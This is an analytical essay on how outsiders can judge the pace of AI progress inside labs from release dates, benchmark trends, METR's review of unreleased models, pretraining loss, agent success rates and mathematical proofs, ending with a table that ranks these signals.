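In June the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued that if AI could improve itself even in a very limited way, labs should ship models and products faster, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts tested the claim the next day. Its chart of how many models each lab had released over the latest four quarters is the best test, because a running total rises whenever a lab releases anything, even if its pace is not increasing. By the second quarter of 2026 the yearly rate was six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for the Chinese company DeepSeek and zero for Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had accelerated steadily.

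Anthropic's release rate had roughly tripled, which implies a rise from only about two releases a year to about six. If eight releases were spread at random over two years, six or more would fall in the second year about 14% of the time. But fuller counts also show Anthropic speeding up, so chance is not the main weakness of the argument.

More frequent launches indicate AI self-improvement only if the release lag stayed about the same, each release improved on the last by about as much as before, and AI caused the faster pace.

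The assumption about lag holds up well for Opus. The four gaps between Opus releases in 2026 totaled 229 days. At the 2025 average of 93 days per gap, they would have totaled 372. If a shorter lag alone explained the difference, the lag would have fallen by 143 days between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. Even if Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the day it was finished, it would then have had Opus 4.6 by mid-September 2025, ten weeks before it released the weaker Opus 4.5. That is very unlikely, so Anthropic almost certainly finished Opus models faster in 2026.

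The assumption that each release brings an equal improvement is much weaker, because labs have moved from large yearly flagships to smaller updates. Release frequency can also understate progress. OpenAI's base models improved far faster in 2026 than in the previous three years, but the company did not launch top models more often.

The assumption about cause is the hardest to check from outside. SwiftAlerts acknowledged that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same chart. It still favoured a modest form of self-improvement, in which engineers use each model to build the tools that train the next one. In support, it cited more efficient use of chips and the hiring of two researchers, Noam Shazeer by OpenAI and John Jumper by Anthropic. Neither is strong evidence, because every lab can use published efficiency methods, and researchers who changed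 jobs in June can't have sped up earlier releases.

Google's record since then also casts doubt on Mollick's claim. By his account, Google was one of the labs without self-improvement in June, but it released eight general-purpose models between 21 July and 18 November. Either Google acquired the ability within weeks, or a lab can release models quickly for other reasons.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives better evidence on cause because it did not rely on launches. METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

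According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. So Mollick may well have been right about Anthropic, but part of the speedup in the SwiftAlerts chart dates from the months when AI was a less important cause.

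Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers similar explanations for Mythos Preview's above-trend scores on coding tests. The scores could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic could also have used an unusually large amount of compute, since the model's price was about five times higher, which suggested it was about five times larger. In that case, the jump would have brought future gains forward and would not have been sustainable. Or AI could have helped with the research. METR's finding on compute counts against the compute explanation for the year as a whole, but not for this model.

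### How benchmark trends handle launch dates

Test scores measure improvement directly, but the release schedule can still distort a trend fitted to them. If a researcher fits a line using one point per record-setting model, a month with four records counts four times as much as a month with one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives every day a score by drawing a straight line between each record-setting model and the next. If the best score rises from 150 to 156 over 60 days, the daily scores climb by 0.1 a day. If a lab also releases a model scoring 153 on day 30, the daily scores stay the same, so it can't make progress look faster by splitting the improvement this way. If each record were instead carried forward until the next one, the extra launch would raise the average score over the 60 days from 150 to 151.5.

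Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including both of these, and reached the same broad conclusions with each. It then fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and compared how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other.

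The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so labs can train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

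Epoch AI dates the speedup on its own index to April 2024, and a smaller speedup of 40% on METR's time-horizon measure to October 2024. Release frequency kept rising in 2025, but that alone does not show that progress sped up again.

Interpolation does not correct for release lag, because the lines still run between public launch dates. If the later of the two models in the first example scored six points higher, the score would have risen by 0.05 points a day over 120 days inside the lab. Calculated from launch dates, the rise would be 0.13 points a day over 45 days, almost three times as fast.

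METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has the same limitation because METR plots each model at its release date. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

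If labs' release lags stay constant, the public trend runs late but gives the right doubling time. If the lags change, the doubling time is wrong. For example, if the typical lag fell by 75 days over a year, that year's public releases would represent 440 days of work inside the labs, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.3 months. If the lag grew by 75 days, the true figure would be about 2.9 months. Safety holds lengthened some lags in 2026, so the public trend may understate the recent pace, but nobody has published enough internal dates to work out by how much.

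METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is also incomplete, and warns readers not to treat it as a full record of the most capable models. It covers only public models, each measurement takes at least one or two weeks, and the page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a figure. When METR revised the test in January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

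Single results are even noisier. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, models would take more than a year to go from 5 to 66 hours. A shift of a few weeks in one launch date is small compared with that uncertainty, but it can affect a trend drawn through many models.

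### Whether a silent lab has stalled

Anyone who concludes that a quiet lab is in trouble is assuming that, if its research were going well, it would have finished a better model by now and released it.

Claude 3.5 Opus is the standard case against the second assumption. In mid-2024 Anthropic promised the model for later that year, but the promise later disappeared from its website. Bloomberg reported that the schedule had slipped and that all three leading labs were disappointed with recent large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, reported instead that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that Anthropic used it to produce training data and to judge the answers of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

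Amodei later denied that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet, so that part of the account is doubtful. The commercial logic is still sound. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If the cheaper model does nearly as well, a lab has little reason to use scarce chips to run the expensive one for customers.

Other silences did reflect trouble, including Meta's delay of Behemoth. The Information reported in late 2024 that OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and some observers concluded that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile.

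OpenAI's own figures now partly support those observers, because its pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But OpenAI kept releasing models in that time, and they improved a great deal, mostly through post-training. Outsiders who judged by the launches would have missed that pretraining had barely advanced.

A long wait for a new model is also less unusual than it seems at the time. By 5 December Anthropic had gone 74 days without a new Opus, but two of the seven earlier gaps between Opus models were longer. The wait for a new Gemini Pro is more striking, at 289 days compared with earlier gaps of 238 and 93. But two gaps are too few to establish a normal wait, and Google released eleven other general-purpose models in the same period, four of them in the Gemini 4 generation. Those releases are at least as consistent with a change of plan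 as with stalled progress.

Commercial pressure makes a gap between releases somewhat more informative than it was in 2024. A lab whose customers move to better models within months loses money by holding one back, so a long gap across all its tiers would need an explanation, though the reason cannot be determined from the gap alone.

### Whether the best public model is the lab's best

This inference fails for Anthropic, because METR saw the unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, the strongest Claude available to ordinary customers dated from September.

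Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates come from informal Slack polls, and people judge their own productivity poorly, so the doubling is more believable than the twelvefold figure. METR's codenames differ from Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell whether one of these models became Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after the report.

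The unreleased models also rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with the Mythos class and otherwise kept its old pace. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that this is what happened. Estimates of the acceleration rose within weeks as new models came in, from at least 1.5 times the old pace in the Opus 5.5 system card in September to about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 times in METR's report.

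Well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave the likely reason in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. He wrote that most of the research happens inside the labs, so people outside struggle to get a strong sense of its speed.

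How far ahead a private model is depends on the lag and on the pace of improvement:

private time horizon ÷ public time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a lag of 30 days gives a ratio of 1.2, and a lag of 105 days gives 1.9. A lab that waits three and a half months before selling a model therefore has another that is nearly twice as capable, by this measure, on launch day. The formula assumes that the lab keeps improving its models at the same rate during the wait, and it understates the difference for a model the lab never sells.

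The public and the lab's staff may also use the same model very differently. Staff can run many copies for days and work without the filters that apply to customers. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, put the difference in computing power at "like 10,000x", a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

### The record of pretraining loss

The pretraining scores that Jakub Pachocki published in November measure loss, also called log-perplexity, so lower is better. They are useful to outsiders because they come from the same test for each base model and do not depend on when OpenAI releases a product.

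In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The published points are roughly consistent with this. If GPT-5.2's loss was about 0.91, the same as GPT-4's, then the loss fell by 0.08 in the three years after GPT-3.5 and by another 0.15, to 0.76, in less than a year.

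METR also noted that standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as a lab adds computing power and data, predict the reverse. Each doubling of compute cuts the part of the loss that a better model could remove by a roughly constant percentage, so each cut is smaller than the last in absolute terms. A lab that only enlarged its training runs at a steady rate would see slower and slower gains. OpenAI must have improved its methods or data, or increased its computing much faster than before.

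Pachocki listed several weaknesses of the measure himself, according to OpenAI:

- Labs test on different data, so their scores are not comparable.
- A score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out post-training. Letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its loss.
- Some of the text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value.

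It is hard to judge the size of an improvement because the lowest possible loss is unknown. Pachocki expects striking new abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.5, but 44% if it were 0.6.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi, who doubts this but concedes that there was little test data. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman repeated that labs' scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft had avoided this problem by running OpenAI's test on its own model, but other labs could do the same only if OpenAI lets them use its private code.

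The test data may also favour newer models. AI writes much of the labs' code, and a model can probably predict text more easily when a closely related model wrote it. If OpenAI's test set contains a lot of recent code, some of the improvement in 2026 could come from this. OpenAI has not published enough about the test set to tell, but the effect would have to be very large to account for a sevenfold change.

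Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to Pachocki's proposal to use it to limit development. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Because of how the measure works, a lab could keep improving its models by reinforcement learning without reaching the limit.

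Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit but weaker against using the record to judge past progress. OpenAI published its figures before any limit existed. It had some reason to look impressive, but also a reason to withhold the figures, since competitors could use them to judge its progress. Under a limit, a lab would instead benefit from understating its model's performance, so figures reported then may be less trustworthy than those already published.

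### Agents at work and mathematical proofs

OpenAI has also published how often its AI agents finish real research tasks without help. According to its November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the estimated rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers.

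METR reported that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks a tenth as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time-horizon trend badly overstates what AI can do at work. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

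Naam is probably right about the level, but the claim about the trend is less certain. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them, whereas research at a company depends on other people's code, unwritten knowledge and changing aims. METR's *Notes* include a similar result from March, that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. But four months is short for a trend, and staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, because it has released less.

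The amount of code that AI writes is a much less reliable guide to progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as before, but Anthropic called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher achieves. By the third quarter the multiple had passed 45, but nothing suggests that Anthropic's progress sped up nearly as much between the two quarters.

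Mathematical proofs are a different kind of evidence because outsiders can check them without trusting the lab. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that they began to produce groundbreaking results once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis likewise came from an unreleased model. Each result shows that the lab had a model capable of producing it by that date, whatever the lab was selling.

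Proofs show only what a model can do at its best, but the number of problems attempted helps show how reliable it is. Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372 problems in the manuscripts OpenAI posted in October, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, a success rate of about 9%. Proofs also cover only mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, but grants that pretraining research depends more on experiments, which take time and chips.

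### How the signals compare

The table ranks six kinds of evidence about the pace of progress inside a lab. In the second column, 1 marks the kind that is most informative to an outsider. In the third, 1 marks the kind that a lab would find hardest to manipulate.

| Signal | How much it tells | Hard to shape | What the lab still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of internal data | 1 | 3 | Whether to allow it, and what to redact |
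| Benchmark trends for public models | 2 | 2 | The launch date, and training aimed at the tests |
| Pretraining loss | 3 | 4 | The test data, and which scores to publish |
| Proofs from unreleased models | 4 | 1 | Which problems to try, and when to announce |
| Agents' success on internal tasks | 5 | 5 | The choice of tasks and the grading |
| Dates and number of releases | 6 | 6 | Everything |

This ranking is a judgement, and the middle places are close. Pretraining loss ranks below public benchmarks because it barely moved for almost three years while OpenAI's models became far more useful. It would rank higher for anyone who wanted early warning, since a lab knows the loss long before it has a product. Proofs are very hard to fake, but they are evidence of a level of ability, and measuring the pace of progress would require results on comparable problems from several dates.

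METR's review ranks first despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, because METR could still state its own conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted material. But the review covers only Anthropic, so to judge OpenAI, an outsider has to combine public benchmarks with loss scores and task results that OpenAI produced itself.
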